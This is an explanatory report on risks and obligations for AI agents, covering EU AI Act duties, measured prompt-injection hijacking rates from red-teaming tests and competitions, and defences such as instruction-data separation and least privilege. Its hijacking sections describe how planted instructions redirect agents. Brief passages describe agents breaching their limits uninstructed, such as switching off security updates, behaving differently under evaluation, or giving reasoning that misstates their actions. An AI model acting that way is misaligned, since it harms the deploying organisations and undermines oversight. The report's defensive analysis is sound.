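# Risk management and robustness obligations for agentic AI systems

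## What an AI agent is and what duties attach to it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications. Since an agent can move money or change a record, the people who make and use it have to consider its mistakes, attempts by outsiders to take control of it, and how to establish later what happened.

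The duties that attach to AI agents come from several sources. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, is binding law, while technical standards, codes of practice and guidance from government agencies are voluntary. Legislators wrote the Act for AI systems of every kind, without a separate category for agents, so applying it to agents takes some interpretation.

### The loop

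Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act on the outside world on its own. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes how a control program, called the harness, lets it do so by running tools in a loop. The harness gives the model its task and a history of the steps so far. The model replies with the next tool to use or a signal that the task is complete. If the model chooses a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Some tools only gather information, for example by reading an email, while others have side effects, such as making a bank transfer.

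*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, reduces the loop to three repeated steps: plan, act and observe. It does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The report uses "plan" to mean output that would pass for planning if a person produced it, and makes no claim about human-like understanding.

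An online shop, for example, might use an agent that answers customer email and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness passes the email to the model along with the shop's instructions, and the model's reply calls for the order record. The record shows a €45 kettle, delivered four days ago. The model next calls for the returns policy, then for a €45 refund, then for an apology by email, and then signals that it has finished. Nobody at the shop has seen any of this. The shop could have built an approval checkpoint into the harness, so that the loop stops before each payment until an employee agrees, but an employee would then have to be available to approve every refund.

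Nobody fixes an AI agent's sequence of steps in advance, which has two consequences according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). First, the same agent may take different routes when given the same task twice. Second, because each result feeds into later steps, nobody can judge a step without knowing what came before it. For example, a refund is routine if the agent has checked the order, but can lose the shop money if it hasn't. If the lookup returns the wrong customer's record, the error carries through every later step.

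An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a job. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that commercial coding tools already ran worker agents in parallel, but that organisations otherwise rarely set out to make agents coordinate. Each sub-agent also needs permissions, generally a subset of its parent's.

### What changes when software acts

If a chatbot misreads a shop's returns policy, somebody gets a wrong answer and may notice, but an agent that makes the same mistake pays out a refund the shop doesn't owe. The shop can perhaps recover the money, but it cannot unsend an email that gave one customer another's address. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can step in. They also warn that many copies of one agent will all repeat the same flaw, which employees who think independently would not.

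An agent can also be misled by what it reads. The shop's instructions and the customer's email both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries issued together in May 2026, gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malicious software. At the shop, a planted instruction might get the agent to refund an order that never existed. *Hijacking* is when an agent carries out an attacker's task instead of its own. Testers measure the danger as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the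 attacker's goal.

An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. The same guidance describes an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require a restart. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls the serious cases "control incidents". It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action that breaches the limits or safeguards set for the agent and that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. The definition therefore excludes a hijacked refund agent, even though the shop loses as much money as it would if the agent had made the same refunds uninstructed. The agencies write of "SI agents" because US federal documents have called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

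When an agent issues a refund, the payment system records it under the shop's account, and the entry looks the same whether the agent was right, mistaken or hijacked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe this as a feature of the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with little access tricks a trusted program with broad access into acting for them. The logs look legitimate, and the misuse is detected late. If several agents and employees share one login, the log does not show which of them acted. *Attribution*, which means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the people behind that agent, then requires an investigation.

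One of the guidance's invented scenarios resembles the shop's situation. A company's support agent looks up customer accounts, and the company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing what access it needs. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions checked at start-up, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The standard defence is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. For the shop, that might mean letting the agent see only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and refund no more than that customer paid. The payment software should enforce the limit, because an attacker could persuade the model to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

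### Managing the risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Reid and colleagues use the same two components. *Risk management* is the repeated process of identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how severe it is, reducing the risk, testing whether the reduction works, monitoring the system in use, and starting again when something changes.

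Some invented figures show why the estimate matters. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month, averaging €60, and wrongly pays one in a hundred. These errors cost about €600 a month. Suppose an attacker also hijacks the agent once in two years and takes €100,000. Spread over 24 months, that is about €4,200 a month, seven times the cost of the everyday errors. Capping refunds at €4,000 a day leaves room for normal refunds and reduces the cost of the attack to about €170 a month, provided somebody notices within a day. The cap does not reduce the €600 lost to everyday errors. The risk that remains after the protective measures is the *residual risk*, and someone at the shop has to decide whether it is acceptable.

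Averages are of limited use here because a small shop might not survive one bad day. Agents are also harder to test than ordinary software. An agent that handled a complaint correctly yesterday may take different steps today, so one passed test is weak evidence. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that, in many settings, reliability over repeated trials matters more than a single success.

Two properties matter in those tests, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness* means continuing to work acceptably despite errors, faults and unusual inputs, such as a customer quoting the wrong order number or a lookup timing out. Language models have known robustness weaknesses, including sensitivity to small changes in wording and a tendency to lose track during long tasks. *Cybersecurity* is the related ability to withstand deliberate attack. An agent can be robust but still insecure, because an attacker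 looks for one unusual input that makes it fail and then reuses it.

### Who is who

Suppose the shop bought its agent from a software firm, which built it on a model from a large AI developer. Under Article 3, a *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes, so someone who uses an assistant to book a family holiday is not a deployer. In the shop's case, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the shop is the deployer. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the model and the agent are separate objects in law, each with its own duties, which may fall on different companies. If the shop had built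 the agent itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer of the system.

Two further roles matter once something has gone wrong. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and holds the account through which it calls its model. EU law uses the word much more broadly, to include providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts in a given task. The refund agent's principal is the shop, even while the agent is writing to a customer. The customer may ask for money but has no authority to order the agent to pay it, and prompt injection succeeds when the agent treats a request from someone without authority as an order.

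### Four kinds of rule

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and at €15 million or 3% for breaches of a list of other duties on providers and deployers. The higher figure applies, except to small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower. Under Article 101, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can itself fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%. Its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines are unlikely to be the first step, since the AI Office has mostly relied on technical talks with model companies and expects to use its formal powers where talks prove insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations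 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

A technical standard turns a general legal requirement into specifications that an engineer can check. Following one is optional, but a provider that complies with a *harmonised standard*, a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities must then prove otherwise. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it complies. For high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and for safety parts of certain products, the standards were still in draft in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues reported a target of completing them in the last quarter of that year.

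Codes of practice are weaker. The one the Commission has endorsed for general-purpose models is voluntary and brings no presumption of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying legal duties. Signing can help a developer facing a fine, because under Article 101 the Commission takes commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

Ignoring guidance does not in itself carry a penalty. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are expressly voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but a company that ignores this advice breaks no rule, though it may be taking a foolish risk.

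### Whether the AI Act covers agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its AI Act help site, the Commission states that agents are not a separate category but are covered by the existing definitions of "AI system" in Article 3(1) and "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63). An agent will typically contain such a model and, with an interface, form a system. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things.

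Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition might miss agents' autonomous actions. His concern has some basis, since Article 3(1) refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" and does not mention actions. But the list is open-ended, and the outputs need only be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", as a model's output does when it triggers a refund. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every element of the definition, and their reading is more convincing.

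The duties that attach to an agent covered by the Act depend on what the agent is for. The refund agent is subject to the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and to data protection law. Since 2 August 2026, its provider must also design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the Commission's guidance on this duty names agents as an example. The Act's detailed risk management and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to the refund agent unless it starts making something like credit decisions. They will apply to an agent that uses much the same loop to screen job applicants, but only from December 2027, because the amendment described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them.

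The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". Nannini and colleagues had already cited that caveat in April 2026, and it still applies after the change of dates. The AI Office is still monitoring developments and has sought outside help with evaluating the safety and security of agents.

A shop that wants to switch on its refund agent, like anyone else responsible for an agent, still has three practical questions. What must it do beforehand? How much resistance to attack is enough, when no one can promise that every attack will fail? If money or data goes missing, whom will an investigator be able to identify?

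## How often agents can be hijacked, as measured in tests

Testing can't prove that an agent will resist every attack, so testers measure how often a chosen set of attacks succeeds. The results vary widely, even for a single model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test in early 2026. When it operated a computer screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, VentureBeat reported from the company's figures. Published rates differ partly because agents differ, but much of the variation comes from how testers choose the attacks and count the attempts.

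### How a hijacking test works

A tester gives the agent a legitimate task. The shop's refund agent, for example, might have to answer the morning's email using a simulated inbox, order database and payment tool. The tester chooses an attacker's goal, such as a €500 refund to an account that belongs to no customer, and plants an instruction to carry it out in one of the emails. When the agent has finished, a program searches the record of its tool calls for that payment, and the attack counts as a success if the payment is there. The tester repeats this with other tasks, goals and wordings, then divides the successes by the attempts.

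The program has to check what the agent did, because the agent's final message may omit some of its actions. An employee who reads "I have answered all twelve emails" would not know if the agent had also done something else.

AgentDojo, an open-source test by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking, and gives the agent tools for each.

### NIST's test of January 2025

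In January 2025 the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, later called CAISI and now CAISSI, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The centre's staff then worked with the British government's AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, which they weren't designed for.

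Both measurements used the same model, but by the second, skilled people had spent time attacking it. The earlier 11% had therefore mostly shown that the model could cope with attacks already in circulation. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times, so these figures are out of date, but old attacks still make poor tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, explains that the company retired two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

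CAISI also measured results separately for five attacker goals, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the goals varied widely in both success rate and potential harm. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy, and it was dangerous because the attacker could then launch other attacks on the user's computer. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose to 80%.

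### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan, in partnership with the UK and US institutes and several AI developers, ran a public competition to try more attacks than a handful of government testers could. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once.

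*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent uses business tools, writes code or operates a computer screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

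Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did notably better than most. Attackers succeeded at least once in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 13 of 37 against Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between capability and attack success was weak, and with only 13 models it could easily be due to chance.

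These rates are not directly comparable with the 81% of January 2025, because the denominator includes every attempt, even drafts that the participant never sent for judging. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Successes come to 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The concealment condition lowers the rates further, although a shop that loses €500 is harmed much the same whether or not the agent conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on the reply.

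The attackers had other advantages in the competition. They could read the agent's whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is fair given what the attackers knew, but it doesn't account for their skill. The rates are averages over 464 people and include many weak attempts, so a specialist could do considerably better.

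After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. Both figures were several times the competition rates because this set left out the attempts that had failed. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, worked on Opus 4.5. Gray Swan concludes that an attacker who can beat the most robust model can probably beat the rest. The sample of 44 is small, but the pattern is clear enough to cast doubt on using a less popular model as a way to stay safe. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

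### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate, the chance of at least one success would be 39% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. Only malicious emails count as attempts, so a shop that receives 1,000 emails a month, one of them malicious, faces one attempt that month.

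Measurements show that real attempts are not independent. In the screen-operating test, single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives more than 99% after 25 attempts and near certainty after 200, but the measured figure at 200 was 78.6%. One reason for the gap is that averages mix easy targets with hard ones. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, so the average is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of success in the vulnerable half and none in the rest. The average is then 43%, while the formula gives 63% for a 1% rate. Whenever rates differ between scenarios, putting their average into the formula overstates the average chance of success after repeated attempts. This would also explain why CAISI's figure rose only from 57% to 80%.

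Attackers who learn from failure can instead make the risk higher than the formula predicts. In the competition, they could read the agent's response, change the wording and try again. For several models, successes came faster for a while after thousands of attempts, possibly because attackers reused an approach that had worked for someone else. A defender may also learn, and block a sender after the third strange email. The formula shows why a 1% success rate is not reassuring, but testers can better estimate the risk from a persistent attacker by directly measuring success over many attempts.

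### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has turned the competition into a series, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now use attacks from these rounds to test new models. OpenAI ran 1,810 of them against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test of attacks hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

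Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's safety report, gives a hijacking rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attackers adapted their attacks and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, had the best result to that date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicise them, but even one verified success would show that the model is not immune.

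| Model | Attack success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | All attempts in the 2025 competition, including drafts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | Attacks that had already beaten at least one model |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Individual attacks in OpenAI's internal test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | At least one success in 200 attempts, operating a screen, without safeguards |
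| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario |

The two 8.5% figures measure different things. Gemini's is an average over all the attacks that hundreds of people tried, while Astra's is the chance that at least one of 15 selected attacks succeeds. If anything, the comparison favours Astra, but the figures don't show by how much. Fable 5's lower figure of 0.41% doesn't justify ranking it above Astra either, because one test covered only coding, while the other also covered business tools and screen operation, where Opus 4.6 did much worse than in coding.

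Tests also differ in what the attacker knows. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the attacker does not know the earlier conversation, so one attack has to work across many different histories. That is harder than attacking a conversation the attacker can read, as the competitors did. Comparisons are most reliable between models in the same test, such as Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

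Even these go out of date quickly. Fable 5 is two updates behind Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has also moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. A rate measured on one version is only a reasonable first guess for the next.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to carry on with the user's request when it encountered them. The company says this did not significantly affect performance on normal tasks. Users don't have to change anything to benefit from this defence.

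The protection reduces successful attacks but doesn't eliminate them. SecurityWeek reported results for an attack method that tries many wordings against the model and develops the promising ones further. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, so an attacker who adapts could still expect to succeed about half the time.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it developed through self-play. In OpenAI's internal test, which also used GPT-Red, attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, about an eighteenfold drop. In the external Gray Swan test, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold drop. The tests differ in several ways, so the gap between the two drops does not prove anything by itself, but a model may well do best against the kind of attacker it trained with. The external result is the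 better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar attacker, although it does not show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the other safeguards.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is separate software that inspects material before the model acts on it. Google uses classifiers to detect injections in content and removes suspicious web addresses, which attackers can use to steal data. It combines these filters with training and requests for user confirmation, so that an attack that gets past one layer may fail at another.

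In the screen-operating test of Opus 4.6, additional safeguards cut the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the attacker is still more likely than not to succeed.

Filters also block legitimate material. Suppose the shop receives one malicious email among 1,000, and its filter catches it but also stops 1% of the genuine ones. The filter has then blocked eleven emails, ten of them from real customers. A looser setting would stop fewer customers but let more attacks through. Attackers can also keep rewording an email until it passes the filter. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. A reported rate of 0% usually means that the defence stopped the attacks its developers had thought of.

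### Separating instructions from data

Training and filtering leave the basic weakness in place, which is that the model that chooses the next action also reads the attacker's text. Some designs remove it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues set out one of them, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee at the shop tells an agent to pay the latest invoice from the courier firm. The agent would work as follows:

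1. A planning model receives the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the courier's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so it cannot send or pay anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a label on each value that records where it came from. The account number carries a label showing that it came from an email.
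4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with rules that the shop has set. One rule might be that an account number from an email is acceptable only if it matches the shop's own supplier records. If it doesn't match, the software stops the payment or asks an employee.

If the email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the planning model never reads it. The second model reads it and may treat it as a genuine instruction, but can return only an amount and an account number. The program has no step that sends the customer list anywhere, and nothing in the email can add one.

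The attacker could instead change the account number, which redirects the money without adding any step. Separating the two models would not prevent this, so the software also needs the labels and the rule in step 4.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these protections in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That seven-point loss is modest for a defence that does not depend on a model recognising an attack. Because rewording the email does not help, an adaptive attacker has to look for gaps in the rules. Someone who has broken into the courier's mailbox could send an invoice for ten times the usual amount, and a rule that checks only the account number would allow the payment. The second model can also return a misleading summary, which the software cannot correct.

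The larger drawback is probably that some tasks can't be planned in advance. A plan works for paying an invoice and for most of what the refund agent does, but not for "Deal with whatever this customer needs", because the steps depend on an email that the planning model is not allowed to read. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and if the software asks for approval too often, employees will start approving without looking. Dziemian and colleagues still recommend such designs, because training alone left every model in their competition open to attack.

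### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The remaining defence is to limit what an attacker gains when an attack succeeds. A shop can apply least privilege through ordinary access controls, cap the agent's payments, or require an employee's approval for large ones. These limits don't change how often the model follows a planted instruction. A test that counts every hijacked tool call might therefore give the same rate with a €4,000 daily cap on refunds as without one, though the loss from a successful attack would be very different.

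The €4,000 daily cap would delay refunds to genuine customers after a faulty batch of kettles. An attacker who discovers the cap can also stay within it. The shop refunds about €2,000 on a normal day, which leaves room for the attacker to take another €2,000. If nobody noticed for 50 days, the theft would reach €100,000, the full amount the cap was meant to protect. The cap slows theft, but the shop benefits only if someone checks the payments in the meantime.

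Approval rules are weaker when they exist only as instructions to the model, because the model may not follow them. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The scenarios measured mistakes more than hijacking. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve.

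### What a regulator can infer from a rate

One verified hijacking proves that an agent is vulnerable under the conditions of the test, while a run of failed attempts only sets an upper limit on how often that particular attack works. If a developer reports no successes in 200 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. A new attack could have a far higher success rate, as tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

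Regulators can compare hijacking rates when testers used the same attacks, scenarios, number of attempts and safeguards. A regulator could reasonably conclude that GPT-6 Astra resists the Gray Swan attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or ask a company why it chose a model that did badly in a test where others did well. The AI Act sets no maximum rate, and a regulator could not apply a single one, say 1%, to the figures that developers publish now. Opus 4.5 would pass a 1% limit on its competition rate of 0.5% but fail on its rate of 2.5% from the rerun of successful attacks.

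A regulator would learn more by asking who the attackers were, how many attempts they had, whether they could adapt their attacks, and which goals they reached. It would also need results for the agent as deployed, with its actual tools and limits. Gray Swan has come closer to this with a public contest in which people attack the harnesses that companies use.

An attack success rate cannot give the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's figures. That probability also depends on how many people attack the agent, and the harm depends on what they can take. At a true success rate of 0.5%, a shop that receives 200 malicious emails a year can expect about one successful attack, but the rate cannot be used to predict whether that attack will cost €4,000 or €100,000.

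## Official guidance from Singapore and six allied cyber agencies

The harm a hijacked or mistaken agent can cause depends largely on what its owner has allowed it to do. Two voluntary official documents from 2026 advise organisations on that choice. Singapore launched its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May.

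According to Mondaq, Singapore has no legislation specifically on the use of AI. Singapore's framework offers a method for working out how much freedom an agent can safely have in a given task. The six agencies cover much of the same ground but also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### How Singapore's framework assesses an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and June 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added case studies. Under the current version, organisations first decide whether to use an agent at all, since ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better. If an agent still looks worthwhile, they estimate the impact and likelihood of what could go wrong.

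Impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent has access to sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether the organisation can undo its actions. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email sent to an outsider. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and the agent's exposure to untrusted material. It also rises if an outside supplier runs the agent and the organisation can't see how it works.

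External systems appear in both lists because data can leak out through them and planted instructions can come in. The shop's refund agent faces both risks, but it follows a set procedure. An agent with the same tools and only the instruction to keep customers happy could do the same damage and would be more likely to do it.

IMDA gives no scores or weights for these factors, so two shops could rate the same agent differently. To make the estimate more concrete, it recommends listing the ways an attacker might compromise the system and tracing how untrusted data can move through it. At the shop, an employee would trace the path from a customer's email through the model to the payment tool, and would see that a stranger's text can influence a payment and where a limit is needed.

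Before it builds anything, the organisation sets limits on which tools and data the agent can reach, how much of the procedure it may decide for itself, and how far the damage can spread if it malfunctions. The limits on damage include a way to take the agent offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in the prompt.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use specific employee records, accept specific expenses and transfer up to a set total. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The hardware also holds the salaries and bank details and never passes them to the agent, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could not extract them from it. However, the limit on the total includes a margin above base salaries, so a false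 expense claim within that margin and the expense caps might still go through.

IMDA also suggests requiring a person's approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own approval requirements, for example for purchases above a certain amount.

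Before launch, the organisation should test whether the agent completes its tasks, calls the right tools in the right order, handles errors and asks for approval when required. It should test the whole workflow repeatedly. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had. After launch, the organisation should monitor the agent and review it again after material changes, such as a change to the underlying model.

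The framework also assigns responsibilities to users. Customers should learn at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work through agents need training in how agents fail and enough practice to do the job by hand. If nobody at the shop has processed a refund by hand for a year, the shop will have trouble issuing refunds when the agent goes offline on a busy day, and access controls can't prevent that.

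IMDA leaves it to the organisation to judge whether the residual risk is tolerable, and sets no threshold.

### A help desk in three tiers

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, went through the assessment for its own IT help desk. It replaced its ticketing system with an agent in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

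| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts once the user confirms its proposal; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the likely cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing; staff do the work |

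Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would close 600 without an engineer. Engineers would review its proposals for 300 and handle the other 100 themselves. This is a sensible use of engineers' limited time. The question about review is a useful addition to impact and likelihood because an approval rule achieves little if nobody has time to follow it.

The main concern is the automated tier, where Dayos classes every action as fully reversible even though an action's consequences may remain after it is reversed. If someone impersonates a colleague and gets that colleague's password reset, Dayos can change the password again, but it can't recover files the impostor has already copied. The confirmation step doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. The boundary between the tiers is also unclear, because the agent is allowed to handle access requests but not permission modifications,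 and granting access usually means modifying a permission.

The audits would catch some mistakes. If the agent mishandles six of the 600 requests, a reviewer who checks a random 10% of all 600 has about a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The audits would probably reveal a recurring fault within a few months, but they would have a 90% chance of missing a single fraudulent reset. The reviewer also relies on the agent's recorded reasoning for each action, and IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. Dayos reported its savings but no error rate, so its case is better evidence of how to sort tasks than of how safely the agent performs them.

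### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners organise their guidance by the source of the risk. *Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, for example when a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. They also include the theft of an agent's credentials, which lets an attacker pose as the agent.

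*Design and configuration* risks come from decisions made at set-up, such as leaving outdated entries on a list of allowed commands or adding the scheduling component to the support agent without reviewing its access.

*Behaviour* risks cover agents that act in ways their developers didn't expect, including ones that behave differently under evaluation. They also cover agents that cause harm by doing exactly as they are told. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change files across the company's devices. A malicious insider who has no authority to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the logs. The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete the logs.

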